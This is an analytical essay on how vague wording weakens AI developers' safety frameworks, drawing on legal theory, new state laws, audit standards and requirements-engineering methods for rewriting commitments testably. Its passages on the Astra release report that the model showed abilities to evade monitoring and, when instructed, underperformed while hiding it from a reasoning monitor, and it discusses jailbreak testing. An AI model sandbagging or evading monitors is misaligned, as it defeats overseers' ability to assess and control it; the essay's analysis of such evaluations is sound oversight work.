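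Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the independent checks. Zhu, the only human coder, settled the disputed cases. When two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 changes, their agreement with Zhu was 0.92 (where 1 is perfect) on what had happened to each commitment, but only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore more reliable than the exact share that went unannounced, although coders from one family of models may make the same mistakes.

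Human experts can also read the same policy differently. Zhu reads version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy as replacing a promise to pause with a promise to "act promptly" to reduce risk. Collman and colleagues read the March 2025 version as still committing Anthropic to pause. Both readings have some support in the text. If Anthropic couldn't protect a model properly, version 2 allowed temporary measures for that model, but it also contained a promise to pause training equally or more capable models.

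### Which measure tracks a loss of precision?

The table compares two simple counts for nine changes. The first is the number of vague or discretionary words in the relevant wording. The second is the number of figures, dates and named bodies, including any on another page that the wording depended on.

| Change | Vague words | Figures, dates and names | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025: "would" becomes "may" | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | Now optional |
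| Google 3.0: updating safety cases | 0 → 2 | 0 → 0 | Now optional |
| xAI, June 2026: a limit on dishonesty becomes "acceptable" risk | 0 → 1 | 1 → 0 | Harder to test |
| Google 3.0: faster AI progress | 1 → 1 | 2 → 0 | Harder to test |
| Google 3.0: who approves a release | 1 → 1 | 3 → 0 | Harder to test |
| Google 3.0: evidence used in monitoring | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Harder to test |
| Google 3.1: yearly update becomes yearly review | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | Weaker, but as testable |
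| Microsoft, 2026: discussing improvements every 12 months, not 6 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 1 | Weaker, but as testable |
| Anthropic 2.0: planning for a pause | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | Deleted |

Counting figures and names is a better simple measure of lost precision than counting vague words. The count of figures and names fell in three of the four cases where a commitment became harder to test, while the count of vague words rose in only one. Counting vague words was better at detecting new discretion, and flagged both promises that became optional. The author chose these cases to illustrate different effects, so they can't show how common each effect is. But Zhu also found that developers repeatedly dropped figures when they changed their triggers and thresholds.

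Neither count measures how strict a promise is. xAI's limit on dishonesty was a lying rate below 50% on MASK, a test of honesty. Anyone could check this, but a model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. Removing the limit made xAI's framework less precise without necessarily making its models much more dangerous.

The last row is the worst case for a word list. Anthropic's first policy included a promise to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford to pause training "if one proves necessary". A list containing "necessary" would flag this phrase and a similar one in the same sentence. Anthropic later deleted the whole promise, so the detector would report two fewer problems even though the policy had lost a commitment. Collman and colleagues noticed the deletion and describe Anthropic's framework as the only one of the five they read that had ever made such a promise.

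Expert readers identified every loss in the table, including the shortening of the evidence list, which both counts missed. They also found gaps unrelated to revisions. Collman and colleagues insert "we assess to" into Google's phrase about models that "pose risks of severe harm", because Google can apply its safeguards only to models it has *judged* dangerous. The same gap made it unclear when OpenAI's promise to halt development applied to Astra. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, ailabwatch points out that xAI doesn't clarify whether "deployment" includes internal use.

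Expert reading is slow, though, and SaferAI's study produced more than 100,000 words of reasoning about twelve frameworks. A program could speed it up by comparing each new version with the last and listing every figure, date, name, list item and firm verb that had disappeared. For the Google 3.0 changes discussed here, the list would contain "2x", "2020-2024", three councils, four sources of evidence and a "will". An expert could check those ten items in a few minutes and then decide whether Google had moved each one elsewhere, replaced it with something equally clear, or dropped it.

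## Why drafters leave words open, and who decides what they mean

A missing figure shows that a framework has become less precise, but not why. The drafters may have learned that nobody could measure the figure, as Anthropic did with its safety buffer, or they may have wanted more freedom than the figure allowed. A smell detector treats both cases alike. Engineers developed smell detection for documents where vagueness is usually accidental, but policy drafters often leave words open on purpose.

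### What smell detection takes for granted

An engineer who runs a smell detector generally assumes that the author wants to be clear. That assumption is reasonable for a specification, because a team that asks for pages to load "quickly" suffers when the builders guess wrong. Someone who drafts a safety framework has mixed motives, because clear wording helps the company's own staff but also lets regulators, competitors and litigants show that the company broke its word. An open word can also let departments that disagree approve the same text.

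The engineer also knows roughly what the system will be, whereas a framework covers models that don't exist yet. Anthropic recalled in February 2026 that language models were "essentially chat interfaces" when it wrote its first policy. Less than three years later they could browse the web and run code. The company had defined its first levels of safeguards in detail but deliberately left the later ones largely undefined.

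Finally, a customer and a supplier can agree on an acceptance test, such as loading a page a hundred times and timing it. Nobody can test a limit on catastrophic risk this way. If no disaster happens in n years under constant conditions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its yearly probability is about 3/n. To show by experience alone that this probability is below one in 10,000, a developer would need some 30,000 years without a disaster. Developers therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, and experts may disagree about what it implies.

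So an assessor who finds a vague word in a framework has to ask whether the drafter knew enough to be more precise and whether precision would have helped.

### Rules and open standards

For decades, legal theorists have studied the choice between a rule, such as "Drive no faster than 50 km/h", and an open standard, such as "Drive at a reasonable speed". Whoever applies an open standard decides case by case what it requires.

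In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars and buses, but it may or may not cover a toy car with an electric motor. Hart calls this feature of general words "open texture". He traces the difficulty to two limits on lawmakers, "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". They can't foresee every case. They wanted a quiet park, but because they hadn't considered toy cars, they hadn't decided how much quiet to give up for children's enjoyment.

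OpenAI was in a similar position in April 2025. It couldn't know what a model at the Critical level would be like, or how much help for defenders it would give up to make attacks less likely. Hart warns that lawmakers who insist on settling such questions early will decide some of them blindly. Where cases vary widely, he thinks it's better to set a general standard, such as a "fair rate" for an industry's prices, and let an agency or a court work out what that standard requires.

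Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), treats the choice as a matter of cost. Lawmakers give a rule its content before people act, while a judge or official gives a standard much of its content afterwards. A rule takes more work to write, but each use of it is cheaper, because people can look up what to do and judges don't have to investigate from scratch. Let d be the extra cost of drafting the rule, s the saving each time someone applies it, and n the number of times. In simplified form, the rule is worth writing if

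n × s > d

If a rule takes 100 extra days to draft and saves five days per decision, it breaks even after 20 decisions. By this reasoning, developers should write specific rules for the decisions they make often. OpenAI's staff may handle monitoring alerts every week, so a 30-minute limit for those alerts is worth drafting. Decisions to release a model at the Critical level are much rarer, so a specific rule for them is less likely to save time overall.

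However, s also includes the cost of mistakes. Suppose a rule would cost an extra $5 million to write, and each use would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000. Its first use would save $10 million on average. With stakes this high, drafting costs hardly matter. A better reason to wait is that the drafters don't yet know enough to write a good rule.

Timothy Endicott argues in *The Value of Vagueness* (2011) that a precise rule can be worse than a vague one even if it takes no effort to draft. One of his examples is the English offence of neglecting a child in a way likely to cause unnecessary suffering or injury to health. A legislature could list the hours a parent may be away and the meals a child must get, but the list would catch some careful parents and miss some cruel ones. A fixed refusal rate for AI models could go wrong in the same way. A model that blocks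 91% of jailbreaks and is available only to vetted users may be safer than one that blocks 96% and is open to everyone. Endicott accepts that vague laws guide people poorly and give officials room to act arbitrarily.

These arguments are strong, but they mostly concern laws that courts and agencies apply. A driver doesn't get to decide whether their own speed was reasonable. Courts also publish decisions, and Kaplow points out that a precedent can make a standard more like a rule. When a developer applies its own standard, it may leave no precedent that outsiders can use.

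Hart points out that in most games the scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer is supposed to apply a scoring rule and can get it wrong. In a game he calls "scorer's discretion", the score is whatever the scorer chooses, so no ruling can be mistaken. OpenAI's leadership has the final word on whether safeguards are sufficient. There can still be a real standard, as long as someone could use it to show that the leadership had got a decision wrong.

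### Anthropic's defence of flexibility

When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, it explained why it was moving towards looser commitments. It had found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had crossed it.

Biology was its main example. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, added that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence of high risk more than nine months after it had tightened its safeguards as a precaution.

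This is Hart's ignorance of fact, mostly a problem with the evidence rather than the wording. A sharper definition of the threshold wouldn't have made the trial conclusive. But a drafter can specify in advance what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. A framework could require the company to treat a model as past the threshold unless the company can rule this out. Anthropic took that approach in practice, and OpenAI did the same with Astra. An assessor could test such a commitment fairly well, since it is easier to agree that a question is still open than to agree on the answer.

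Karnofsky's other main argument is about incentives. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt extremely expensive safeguards or stop work. He thought it would be a mistake for a single company to pause like this. So staff would have been under constant pressure to argue that no model had reached the threshold, which would have made the risk assessments worse. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals and regular reports on the risk, whatever it is.

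He defends the loose wording of Anthropic's promises about competitors in a similar way. Anthropic often can't find out what safeguards its rivals use, especially on models they haven't released. If it promised to pause unless it had positive evidence about those safeguards, it might have to make a costly pause that nobody thought was wise.

Anthropic could also have kept the old structure by defining its higher levels of safeguards to be easy to meet, but it decided that this would undermine the intended spirit of the policy. Such definitions might have been testable while requiring safeguards that were too weak.

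Some of these reasons support a weaker promise rather than a vaguer one. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model's weights against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". If so, Anthropic shouldn't promise to do it alone. But it can still precisely describe the lower level of security it does promise.

### Replies from critics

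GovAI accepts much of this defence. Its reviewers think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain a commitment it won't follow, and they came to view version 3.0 more favourably as they studied it. But they also report that some people lost trust in Anthropic because it had let readers believe the promise to pause was firmer than it was, when a footnote had always allowed exceptions.

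Other critics find this hard to excuse. If the promise depended on what competitors did, or on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was wise, the company could have said so prominently in 2023, since a conditional promise can be as clear as an unconditional one. Some people who based career decisions and other plans on the stronger reading consider the change a broken promise.

GovAI's more practical objection is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, so it is "grading its own homework". Anthropic must have outsiders review a risk report only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic argues that no well-established organisations exist to do this more widely, and GovAI replies that a commitment to use them would encourage people to set them up. GovAI also suggests promises that Anthropic could make without predicting anything about future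 models, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deploys a model above a certain capability level. These would be a relatively small burden on Anthropic, and an outsider could check them.

A developer can honestly read an open standard in its own favour. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes experiments in which pairs of people read the same file from a real injury claim for $100,000, and each took one side. Those playing the plaintiff predicted that a judge would award about $14,500 more than those playing the defendant did, even though the experimenters paid them for accuracy. When people learned their side only after reading the file, 6% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% when they learned it beforehand.

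The participants were students with small sums at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over. The timing still matters, because OpenAI doesn't commit to setting its efficacy thresholds before it sees the test results. If it sets them afterward, the people choosing them could already know the results and the launch date, like the students who knew their side before they opened the file.

### Precise promises are easier to enforce

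American law gives companies another reason to be vague. Courts treat some claims as "puffery", meaning they are so general or subjective that no reasonable person would rely on them as fact. Companies usually aren't liable for false advertising over such claims, even exaggerated ones.

*Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997) shows the distinction in one set of advertisements. A seed company advertised a slow-growing grass with the slogan "Less is More" and the claim that it needed 50% less mowing. The federal appeals court for the western states considered the slogan puffery but allowed a challenge to the 50% claim because it was specific and measurable. A requirements reviewer would also separate the two phrases, but would ask the author to fix the slogan, while a cautious lawyer would worry more about the number.

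In 2017, the same court applied this thinking to a corporate policy. Investors had sued HP because it promoted its ethics code while its chief executive, Mark Hurd, was allegedly breaching it. The court rejected the claim. It called such codes "inherently aspirational", so publishing one didn't amount to a statement that everyone at HP followed it.

Safety frameworks are more detailed than most ethics codes, and no court appears to have decided whether a phrase like "sufficiently minimized" is puffery. Vague wording also doesn't fully protect a company. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements a company made when selling shares, the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it can still mislead if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI wrote that "we believe" Astra's safeguards sufficiently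 minimize the risk. If a court applied the same reasoning, it would look at what OpenAI knew and had checked, and wouldn't need an exact definition of "sufficiently".

Drafters also have reasons to be precise. In the privacy studies described earlier, people trusted vague statements somewhat less. Business customers may also want commitments they can verify. But a drafter worried mainly about lawsuits will usually find the vaguer sentence safer.

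### Laws that make frameworks binding

Until recently, a developer that broke its own framework mostly risked embarrassment. This has begun to change.

| Scheme | What it adds | Who can hold the developer to it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking one's own framework | The state's attorney general, through the courts |
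| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | The state's attorney general |
| Illinois' SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An annual independent audit | An outside auditor, to begin with |
| EU code of practice | A way to show compliance with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |
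| White House accord, September 2026 | Outside auditors for six companies | Nobody, since the accord is voluntary |

SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach certain topics, such as capability thresholds and safeguards. The law doesn't set the thresholds itself, so each company drafts the promises that the state may later enforce against it. This gives the company a reason to promise little or to write vaguely. The maximum penalty is small for a company with annual revenue above $500 million, the law's cut-off for large developers, so this incentive may be weak, although the bad publicity from a finding of a violation would add to it.

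SB 53 separately bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This reduces the protection a company gets from using an open word. A company that called its safeguards "appropriate" while hiding test results that showed them failing could violate the ban even if nobody could define the word.

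It matters which document counts as the framework. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* under SB 53, and the document also serves as the public summary that the EU code requires. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and a reduction of risks to "acceptable levels", without setting a level for either. It doesn't repeat the Preparedness Framework's promise to "halt further development". "Appropriate" appears more than a dozen times in the document's 20 pages. If residual risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model until further measures "sufficiently minimize risk", a familiar phrase that is now in a document California can enforce.

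The attorney general might argue that the halt clause is binding too, because OpenAI writes that the two frameworks "together describe" its practices. That case would be harder to make than one based on the designated document. Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

This split doesn't prove that either company is trying to avoid liability. OpenAI gives the plausible reason that the laws use their own definitions and computing-power thresholds to determine which models they cover, and the Preparedness Framework doesn't use these. The legal document also contains some firmer commitments, such as requiring OpenAI to assess the document at least every 12 months and to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. But readers must now check which document contains each of OpenAI's promises.

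New York's legislature at first went further than California's. The RAISE bill it passed in June 2025 would have barred companies from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This was a traditional open standard, because the state and its courts would have decided what was unreasonable. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law closer to SB 53. Developers must also report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), a deadline that leaves much less to interpretation.

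The EU code also has open wording, but it comes with more guidance and a regulator. Companies that sign the code agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must define risk tiers in measurable terms and justify how they decide what is acceptable. The code also defines "appropriate", roughly as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something better. A measure can therefore be judged by its purpose and compared with existing practice. Two experts could still disagree about the state of the art, but they would be looking at the same published methods.

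OpenAI describes its cybersecurity tiers as "measurable thresholds", but the second tier still leaves room for interpretation because it depends on "substantial" help and "reasonably hardened" targets. OpenAI has set no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. Unlike an outside reader, the European Commission can object to such wording and ask for more.

### Can an auditor test "appropriate"?

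The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large developers. Some companies may have auditors sooner than the Illinois law requires, because Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the White House accord to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what to audit against.

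ISAE 3000, the main international standard for audits of things other than historical financial accounts, requires auditors to decline an assurance engagement unless the criteria are suitable. Criteria are the benchmarks auditors use to measure whatever is under review. The standard lists five characteristics that make criteria suitable, and the last column of the table shows how they apply to OpenAI's promise of "appropriate safety mitigations".

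| Characteristic | What it requires | Does "appropriate" have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Helps the intended readers make decisions | Yes |
| Completeness | Omits nothing likely to affect those decisions | Partly: OpenAI mentions capability and the type of release, but no level of risk |
| Reliability | Different practitioners reach reasonably consistent results | No |
| Neutrality | Free from bias | Doubtful while the developer supplies the meaning |
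| Understandability | Readers can understand the conclusion | Only loosely |

Reliability is nearly the same as the requirement that two competent assessors usually agree, so untestable commitments generally fail it. ISAE 3000 also states that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. American accountants' professional standards have long warned against undefined terms such as "general review", "check" and "test" in engagements where an auditor carries out agreed steps and reports the results.

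Yet auditors routinely sign opinions that contain vague words. In a financial audit, they conclude that accounts "present fairly, in all material respects" a company's position. In a SOC 2 report, a common type of security audit that OpenAI also uses, they judge whether controls were "suitably designed". Neither "fairly" nor "suitably" has a cut-off. The opinions are still useful because thousands of pages of accounting rules, published control criteria and decades of practice guide how auditors apply those words. Auditors also answer to regulators and sometimes courts.

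"Appropriate" could pass in the same way, but only if someone published more detailed criteria and auditors learned to apply them consistently. Until then, an auditor could give a sound opinion on narrower matters, such as whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the required reports. Readers could mistake a clean opinion on procedure for evidence that the risk is low, so a public audit report would need to make clear whether the auditor had examined the procedure or the risk.

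### Who decided that Astra's safeguards were sufficient?

OpenAI applied an open-ended standard without such criteria when it released Astra. On August 7, 2026, it announced that the model might be at the Critical level and reported scaling up tests of its safeguards and security so that they would be "appropriate" for a model with these abilities. It released the model 27 days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the clearest account of the decision. Staff compiled an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then determined that the safeguards were "sufficient for Astra's public launch". The account doesn't specify whether the chief executive or a delegate decided this, and it mentions no board review.

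The decision on capability came first, and OpenAI seems to have made it cautiously. The Critical threshold requires working exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, or new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's experts tested Astra on a browser and an operating system. Astra took 29 hours to break into a build of the browser that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release. It broke the operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra separately, saw it solve 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI chose the reading that required stronger safeguards, though it could have used "many" and "hardened" to argue that Astra fell short of the threshold.

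The evidence that those safeguards were sufficient is more extensive than a few test scores:

- Four private companies looked for jailbreaks, with more information about the safeguards than ordinary users get. They found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.
- OpenAI ran automated attacks, one measured part of which used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip. These did find new jailbreaks that drew out help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.
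- The much-quoted 91.5% refusal rate, with a 95% interval of 88.4% to 94.4%, was for the model alone, without the other safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products.

Some evidence points the other way. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of the model acting as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about how well people could monitor Astra overall. In one of OpenAI's own tests, researchers told Astra to underperform and hide it. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these cases, compared with nearly all of them when GPT-5.6 Sol was tested. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. However, Astra did this only when instructed, and in a different test, monitors that could also see its actions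 caught every attack.

OpenAI's published account doesn't explain how the leadership weighed these results against each other. For biology, the card lists numerical thresholds that would suggest a model had become dangerous. On one virology test the threshold is 31%, about the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and Astra scored 56%. For several newer tests, OpenAI consulted 14 outside experts before choosing thresholds, which it calls preliminary. So the company can choose a number under uncertainty and explain where it came from, but its discussion of the safeguards gives no comparable pass mark.

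OpenAI has a legitimate reason to withhold some of the evidence, since the internal report contains details that could help attackers. But publishing a pass mark for refusals or monitoring would seldom help them. The framework also requires the internal report to assess the residual risk of severe harm, but the public summary contains no overall estimate of that risk.

OpenAI said on September 1 that it believed the safeguards were sufficient, while it was still running a new wave of attacks on them. Six days after the release, it expanded the card's discussion of its alignment tests to stress that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable everywhere. Neither fact shows that the decision was wrong, but both would have mattered less if OpenAI had published what results would have made it delay the release.

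The people who decided also had a commercial interest in the answer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. OpenAI did give up some of that revenue, at least temporarily, by limiting Astra's most advanced abilities to a handful of partners. Outsiders can't tell whether commercial pressure affected the decision, or whether a disinterested panel would have decided differently.

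In Hart's terms, the leadership's ruling was final, and it isn't clear what would have shown it to be mistaken. The document designated under SB 53 gives a regulator somewhat more to examine. In it, OpenAI commits to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons "may no longer hold". In an investigation, California's attorney general could ask for that record, check whether it lists any such conditions for Astra, and see whether any have since occurred.

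## Rewriting a vague commitment so that it can be checked

To make a vague commitment testable, a drafter has to supply what the vague word leaves out. Requirements engineers have designed several methods for doing this in software and machinery. A drafter could also apply them to OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model at the High level until its risks are "sufficiently minimized".

### Fit criteria

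A fit criterion is a measurement that decides whether a solution meets a requirement. O'Reilly's *Fit Criteria and Rationale* gives the example of a requirement for a rope "of a suitable size". Nobody can test a rope against that requirement until it specifies measurements, such as a diameter of 2 centimetres and a length of 2 metres.

Robertson and Robertson (2009), in *Atomic Requirements*, record each requirement's fit criterion next to a plain description and a rationale. One of their requirements is for a library system to identify "all outstanding books on loan to a Borrower". "Outstanding" could mean every book the borrower hasn't returned, or only the overdue ones. The fit criterion settles this by counting loans that expire today or earlier, so a book due back today is included.

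In RE Magazine's *Sharing my doubts on acceptance criteria*, the software consultant Karol Frühauf asks why a vague requirement needs a separate criterion when the requirement itself could be made precise. Suzanne Robertson replies that the people who want a system rarely talk in measurable terms. If the analyst discards their original wording, it becomes much harder to involve them when something changes. Similarly, if OpenAI replaced "sufficiently minimized" in its safety framework with a percentage and deleted the aim, readers would find it harder to argue later that the percentage no longer served that aim.

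### Planguage

Tom Gilb's specification language, Planguage, breaks a measurement into parts, which he explains in *How to Quantify Quality* (2005). A Scale defines what to measure and in what units, and a Meter is a practical way of measuring it. A Goal is the level to aim for, and a Fail level is the level at which the result is unacceptable. Qualifiers specify the people, places and times that the numbers apply to. For example, Gilb turns "environmentally friendly" into the percentage of a defined thing, such as water, that defined changes destroy in a defined place and period.

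People can agree on a number but disagree about what it measures. In an example from Modern Analyst's *Specifying Quality Requirements With Planguage*, a developer measures the time until a report starts to appear on the screen, while the user measures the time until the whole report appears. A precise Scale prevents this dispute, and would have prevented the confusion over Anthropic's three-month testing interval.

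Gilb points out that a requirement can be quantified without being measurable. "I want to take a trip to the moon in nine picoseconds" is clear. Similarly, a developer could promise to keep the yearly probability of a catastrophe below one in 10,000. That promise has a Scale and a Fail level but no adequate Meter, so it isn't testable.

### EARS

Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)*, describe a set of sentence templates that they developed at Rolls-Royce for aircraft engine controls. Every sentence names who or what must act and uses "shall" for the required action. A keyword shows when the requirement applies. The examples here are invented:

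| Keyword | When the requirement applies | Example for a safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always | The developer shall publish a risk report every six months |
| When | After an event | When a model reaches High, the developer shall inform the board |
| If, then | After something unwanted | If monitoring fails, then the developer shall suspend access |
| While | During a continuing state | While a model is at Critical, the developer shall log all access to its weights |
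| Where | Only if a feature is present | Where a model can browse the web, the developer shall test it for hacking |

The choice between "when" and "while" could have settled much of the dispute about OpenAI's promise to halt development. Under "when OpenAI determines that a model is Critical", the duty would begin once the company made that finding, whereas under "while a model is Critical" it would begin as soon as the model had the relevant abilities, even if no one had noticed them.

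Mavin and colleagues used the templates to rewrite 36 requirements from European engine safety rules as 47 requirements, reducing the average length from 37 words to 26. By their count, the rewriting eliminated untestable requirements and reduced vagueness. But one of the new requirements still forbids "unacceptable thrust or power oscillations", which nobody can test without a limit defined elsewhere. They acknowledge that classifying vagueness is a matter of opinion, and that some vagueness is hard to remove from high-level requirements before engineers have made the design decisions.

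OpenAI's promise also fits the template easily: "While a model is at the High level, OpenAI shall not deploy it until OpenAI has sufficiently minimized the associated risks." The actor and the trigger are clear, but the standard is as vague as before. The three rewrites below use the EARS sentence structure, and each specifies the standard differently. Their wording and figures are illustrative.

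### A measured bar

> While a model is at the High level in cybersecurity, OpenAI shall not release it to the public until testing shows, with 95% confidence, that its safeguards fail in fewer than 1% of attacks.

The sentence needs a definition of the test, which could look like this in Planguage:

```
Ambition:  people cannot get serious help with cyberattacks
Scale:     % of attempts by [Attacker] on [System] that obtain [Help]
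Attacker:  a professional tester with two hours per attempt
System:    the complete product, as the public will use it
Help:      a working exploit for a flaw that has no fix
Meter:     299 attempts, on tasks drawn at random from a pool
           that an outside laboratory keeps secret
Fail:      1% or more
Pass rule: no successful attempt in the 299
```

The "System" line matters because a test of the model alone can't show whether the complete product would pass. Without the product's other safeguards, Astra let through 8.5% of jailbreak requests, which would exceed a 1% limit for the model alone.

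The number of attempts comes from a short calculation. Suppose the safeguards really do fail 1% of the time. They then have a 99% chance of blocking each attempt, and a chance of 0.99ⁿ of blocking n independent attempts in a row. For a perfect result to be convincing, this chance has to be below 5%:

0.99ⁿ < 0.05, so n > ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

With 299 attempts, the chance is 4.95%. So if the true failure rate were 1% or more, the safeguards would pass the test less than 5% of the time. (This doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability that a product which passes is below 1%. That also depends on how likely it was to be safe before the test.)

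The commitment has to include the confidence level. If two of the 299 attempts succeeded, OpenAI could report a failure rate of 0.67%, which is below 1%. But at the same confidence level, the true rate could be as high as about 2.1%.

Allowing no failures is hard on good safeguards, because a single unlucky result blocks the release. A drafter can allow a few failures by requiring more attempts:

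| Failures allowed | Attempts needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

Safeguards twice as good as the commitment requires would usually fail all three versions of the test. A developer therefore has to aim for a failure rate well below 1%, and will be tempted to repeat a test it fails. Safeguards with a true failure rate of exactly 1% have about a 5% chance of passing a single test, but a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14. The commitment should limit the number of tests or require the developer to count every result.

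### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the attacks the product will face. Either assumption may fail when people are deliberately looking for weaknesses.

Test attacks often share a method. Suppose a laboratory writes 300 prompts as ten variations on each of 30 tricks, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction for clustered samples makes the 300 prompts equivalent to about 55 independent ones. If no prompt caused a failure, the test would support a limit of about 5%, not the 1% that 300 independent prompts would support.

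Real attackers also learn from each attempt. Someone who finds a trick that works can reuse it and share it with others, so the attackers' success rate jumps from close to zero to nearly 100%. Safeguards that block 9,999 of 10,000 random prompts may provide little protection if attackers can find the one that gets through.

Counting teams of attackers instead of prompts partly addresses this problem, because each team can adapt during its search, but it makes the sample very small. Even if we treat the four companies that found no severe jailbreaks in Astra as independent teams chosen at random, the 95% upper limit on the chance that a fifth would find one is 53%.

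A more useful measure may be how much expert work it takes to break the safeguards, which OpenAI's framework already lists as a possible metric. Readers can't derive a probability from "No team found a working attack in 500 hours," but they can see what sort of attacker the safeguards have withstood.

### A procedural bar

> OpenAI shall not release a model at the High level to the public until the UK's AI Security Institute has agreed in writing that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. OpenAI shall publish the institute's reasons by the day of release.

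(The institute is only an example here, and may not want this role.)

An outsider could check this promise with a letter and two dates. It still uses the words "sufficiently minimized", but OpenAI no longer decides whether that standard is met. This makes it much stronger than a promise to wait for approval from OpenAI's own leadership, though both would be equally easy to check.

Naming the body in advance prevents the developer from looking for a friendlier reviewer after seeing the results. The body also has to be independent in practice. Anthropic's rules against financial interests and close personal ties would be a good start.

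The wording also has to cover reviews that end without a conclusion. The institute reached no overall conclusion about how well people could monitor Astra, so under this rewrite OpenAI would have had to wait. Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compare safety frameworks with international risk management standards and recommend that developers specify when and to what extent they will involve outside experts, and how they will handle insufficient evidence.

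Under a procedural bar, a careless reviewer could approve a dangerous model and OpenAI would still have kept its promise. Publishing the reviewer's reasons reduces this danger because other experts can criticize them. Over several releases, the reasons would also show how the reviewer interprets "sufficiently".

### An argued bar

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as an organized argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is "acceptably safe" for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. A commitment could require one:

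> While a model is at the High level, OpenAI shall not release it to the public until OpenAI has published a safety case that states its claims, the evidence for each claim, and the results that would refute each claim. If any of those results occurs, then OpenAI shall suspend public access within 72 hours and keep it suspended until OpenAI has published a corrected safety case.

Safety cases for AI usually argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards prevent harm despite the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm, according to Stelling and colleagues. The first argument isn't available for a High model, since the model reached that level by having the ability. A simple case for a cybersecurity model might therefore contain these claims:

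| Claim | Evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Users can't easily get a working exploit | Attacks by outside experts | Someone gets one with less than 40 hours' work |
| Monitoring stops misuse early | Drills in which staff pose as attackers | An attack in a drill goes unnoticed for an hour |
| The model doesn't attack systems on its own initiative | Tests that give it a chance to cheat, and logs of internal use | One attack that nobody requested |

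The third column makes the commitment testable because experts can usually agree on whether an attack in a drill went unnoticed for an hour, even if they never agree that an argument is convincing.

New evidence can also weaken a case without refuting any of its claims. For example, the monitor that read Astra's reasoning missed most instances in which the model underperformed because it was told to. This weakens any argument that relies on such a monitor to detect hidden behaviour, even though it doesn't show that Astra attacks systems on its own initiative. A good case would therefore also specify what would make its evidence unreliable.

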